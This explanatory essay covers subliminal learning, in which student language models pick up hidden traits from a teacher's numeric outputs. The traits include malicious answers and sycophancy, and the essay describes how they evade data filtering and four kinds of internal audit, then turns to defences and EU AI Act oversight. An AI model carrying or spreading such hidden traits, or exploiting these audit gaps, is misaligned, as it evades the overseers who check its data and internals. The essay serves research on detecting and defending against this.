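Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that, besides teachers with harmless preferences for animals, Cloud and colleagues used teachers that gave malicious-seeming answers. Students trained on these teachers' numbers became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, although the researchers had removed numbers with known negative associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering left some meaningful references in the data. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying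 which trait they go with. If so, asking a model to inspect the data would not help much either.

A student model can learn something different from what its teacher was told. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared students whose teachers were told to love cats with students whose teachers were told to hate them. When asked what animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teachers had passed on the topic but little of the attitude. The attitude made more difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher was told to love it and 3% if the teacher was told to hate it.

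### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on only if teacher and student were very similar, such as two versions of the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose that both start with the same internal settings, and that training moves the teacher's settings by a small amount $\Delta$. For a given input, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each setting affects the output. If the student trains to match that output by reducing the squared error, its first step points along $J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta$, and

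$$\Delta\cdot\big(J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta\big)=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Whatever the input, the first step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's settings, and it usually moves the student towards them. A student that starts with different settings has a different matrix, so the result no longer has to be positive.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, studied a small case close to this calculation. A teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. A student that starts from the same random settings then trains only on pictures of random noise, learning to match extra outputs of the teacher that played no part in the teacher's own training. Afterwards, the student can classify digits well above chance, though it never trained on one. Madl found that the more closely the student's first training step matched the direction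 in which training had moved the teacher's settings, the more of the teacher's ability the student acquired, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

In larger language models, however, Madl found that some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model even when the two don't share a starting point. In one test, he removed a company's name from everything the student trained on. The probability the student gave that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level.

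This is similar to interference between features in superposition. A language model has a direction for each word it can write, and because there are many more words than dimensions, the directions overlap. When the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for words whose directions are close to that of the company's name, the name's probability rises too. Madl confirmed this by making the name's direction perpendicular to those of its neighbours. The effect collapsed, whereas random changes of the same size left it intact. A model can therefore still learn to favour a forbidden word after the word has been deleted from its training data.

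### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how researchers train and test the student. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by adding a small adjustment to a model's weights instead of changing all of them. The effect was strongest for medium-sized adjustments and disappeared when they changed all the weights (full fine-tuning). Later experiments produced it with full fine-tuning too, but only with better-chosen learning rates and up to a million training examples. Developers therefore cannot count on full fine-tuning to prevent it.

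Test conditions mattered even more. Nief and colleagues trained one set of students to favour wolves, using an introductory instruction that said the model was ChatGPT. When they tested these students with the same instruction, 97.9% of answers contained "wolf". When the instruction correctly said the model was Qwen, 0.9% did. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that such a fragile effect may tempt researchers to focus on the traits that transferred and drop the rest, which would make the effect look more general than it is.

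Researchers are also trying to find the hidden signal or weaken it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes work that traces the signal to a few "divergence tokens", and a defence that leaves these tokens out of training. According to Amjith and colleagues, divergence tokens are the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different numbers, and leaving them out mostly removes the effect. Another defence compares several datasets for the same task. If a trait is found in only a minority of them, the defence keeps it from showing in the model's answers but does not stop the model from learning it.

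Inspecting data is still useful, because people can find wrong labels and offensive text. But for data that another model wrote, overseers also need to know which model wrote it and what traits that model has. They cannot learn this by reading the data when it consists only of numbers.

### Four responses and their costs

Developers could train models to use features that people can perceive. Adversarial training partly does this, and it can help when image quality varies. Engstrom and colleagues also mention evidence that robust models do well when developers reuse them for other tasks. But adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered images, as the tests on medical images showed.

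A network that resists small changes may also still rely on features people cannot see. Networks can learn to predict race from badly degraded X-rays, so a robust network might still use race. Where people cannot see the answer at all, this response would remove much of the reason for having the network. For example, a network limited to the signs that cardiologists already recognise in an electrocardiogram would probably find fewer weak hearts.

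Judging a model by its outcomes avoids that loss because nobody has to perceive the feature. The electrocardiogram trial showed that doctors could find more weak hearts by acting on a signal they could not fully read. But outcomes take time to arrive, and rare failures need a great many cases. If a model fails with probability $p$ in each case, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is

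$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn},$$

which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. To show with this confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases, testers would need about 30,000 cases without a failure. Even that would apply only to the conditions they tested. An overseer who tested the wolf-loving students only under the Qwen instruction would have found nothing wrong.

Outcome tests can also miss a weak trait. Amjith and colleagues found that students of teachers that hated owls never named an owl as their favourite animal. The students still gave "owl" a higher probability than the original model did, so the training had changed them.

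People could instead learn the model's concept, as the grandmasters may have done with some of AlphaZero's. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this will require new words. People coined "doomscrolling" to name a new habit, and a short name for a machine's concept would let them discuss it and combine it with other ideas. A new word also avoids implying that the machine's concept is the same as a familiar human one. If researchers find part of a network that responds to happy and sad reviews and call it "sentiment", they may forget to ask how it differs from what people mean by sentiment.

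Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested one way to do this with Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent the word until asking for "a [new word] answer" produced answers of a certain kind, such as flattering or very short ones. Across seven concepts, the new words moved Gemma's answers an average of 92% of the way from its usual answers to the example answers used in training.

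They also asked Gemma to describe each new word, then replaced the word in the prompt with the description. On average, the descriptions produced 83% of the difference, so they were often accurate enough to work. But for a word that made Gemma use "like" unusually often, the description produced only 32%, compared with 103% for the word itself.

Some of Gemma's descriptions worked for reasons that people would not guess. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". A person can use one to control a model without understanding why it works.

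Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues mostly tested concepts that people already had, such as flattery and brevity. Their results show that a new word can pick out something a model has learned, but not that the word helps people understand a concept that is new to them. The grandmaster study is small but gives more direct evidence on that question. Both methods take time for each concept, and a large model may have a great many concepts.

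The remaining response is to examine a model's internal numbers directly. Amjith and colleagues did this with a method they call a weight lens, which looks for a hidden trait in the adjustments that fine-tuning made. For each English word $w$ in the model's vocabulary, they computed

$$s(w)=\sum_m \big\lVert \hat\tau_w^{\mathsf T}\,\Delta W_m\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta W_m$ is the adjustment to the $m$th matrix and $\hat\tau_w$ is the direction that the base model uses for the word. A high score means that the adjustments push the model's internal numbers strongly along that direction.

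The lens ranked 12,688 words for each student, placing the student's trait first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. When the choice was narrowed to 30 possible answers, the lens ranked the trait first for 25 students, compared with at most 17 when the answers were ranked by the probabilities the students gave them. Some word ranks first even for a student with no trait, but comparing the lens's scores with those for ordinary students separated students with a trait from those without one almost perfectly.

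This is a strong result for simple traits, and it means an auditor does not need to read the numbers the student trained on. But the auditor needs access to both the original and fine-tuned models, and the lens can only find traits that match a word or phrase on its list. It would miss concepts that people have no word for, which are the ones overseers most need help with.

An audit of a model's internals can also give false reassurance. Madl trained student models to inherit sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, from a teacher model. The students acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it in two families of model. Madl concludes that an audit can work only if it examines the part of the model that carries the trait, and that this part differs between traits.

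These four responses solve different problems. Only outcome checks work while the feature remains unknown, but an overseer cannot use them to judge whether the model's grounds for a prediction are acceptable. Teaching people a concept or examining the model's internals might make that judgment possible. Training the model towards visible features makes its grounds easier to approve, but discards signal that might benefit patients or users.

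### Whether capable models come to share people's concepts

If more capable models come to use the concepts people use, overseers may have less to worry about over time. One version of this idea, John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so many different kinds of mind would settle on the same concepts. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas are far more useful for predicting what it will do than the position of one molecule.

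In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, including pictures and text, are converging on a shared representation of reality. They compared networks by checking whether items that one network represents as similar are also represented as similar by another. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it tended to match vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether that means strong agreement or large remaining differences.

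In their case for new words, Hewitt and colleagues consider a similar view, that the gap between machine and human concepts will close by itself as models improve. They accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance, but they expect it to widen once machines do things that people do not yet know how to do. They also expect adversarial examples, which people cannot reason about, to persist.

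Much of the evidence for convergence compares models with one another, so it does not show that models agree with people. Transferable adversarial examples suggest that two networks can share a non-robust feature that no person sees. Gemma and Gemini both treated "lack" as meaning something like "brief", which people do not. However, both models come from Google, so similar training may explain the agreement.

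Muttenthaler and colleagues reported in 2023 that making vision models larger had almost no effect on how well they matched people's judgements of which objects are alike. The training data and objective mattered much more. In 2025, Muttenthaler and others trained vision models to follow such judgements, and the models also became better at handling data that differed from their training data. So models can become more like people without becoming less useful, at least on tasks where people's own concepts work well. This may not hold for chess, where Lomasov and colleagues found a weaker match with people's concepts in a network's deeper layers.

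The two views may be right about different tasks. People's concepts of animals and furniture have proved useful in many settings, so a model whose task involves animals and furniture would probably learn similar concepts. Nobody had a concept for sex differences in the retina before networks found them, so there was no human concept for a model to converge on.

### What European law asks of overseers

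The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware that people tend to rely on machines too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output in a particular case, and to stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, a stricter rule generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match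 before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Outcome checks could meet part of Article 14, because it does not explicitly require overseers to perceive the feature behind an answer, or even to know what it is. Good trial results show overseers what a system can do and for whom it works badly. They can also help people interpret an output. A doctor who knows that most flagged patients do not have a weak heart will read a positive result more accurately than one who has only seen a heat map.

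Outcome checks alone would probably not be enough, because they describe groups of past cases and the overseer has to be able to act on the present one. A doctor cannot use an average error rate to decide which of today's answers to reject. The doctor needs some sign that a case is unusual, such as a warning that the electrocardiogram came from a machine the network has never been tested on, or a second measurement such as an ultrasound scan. Results that arrive a year later come too late to prevent harm to this patient, although they may show that the hospital should stop using the network.

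A system with good outcome data, automatic warnings, a second test and a clear rule for when to stop might satisfy the article even if nobody could perceive the features the network uses. How regulators and courts will interpret "effectively overseen" is still uncertain, and oversight that is proportionate for a warning that leads to a harmless scan may not be enough for a system that rejects job applicants.

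Imperceptible features would cause the most difficulty under the rule about identifying people. Two officers can confirm a match by comparing the faces themselves. If the system has matched two photographs using a pattern that neither officer can see, they may reject a correct match or, if they trust the system too much, approve a wrong one. Better outcome data would show how often the system is right, but the article requires them to verify this match separately, so they need evidence of their own, such as a fingerprint or an identity document.
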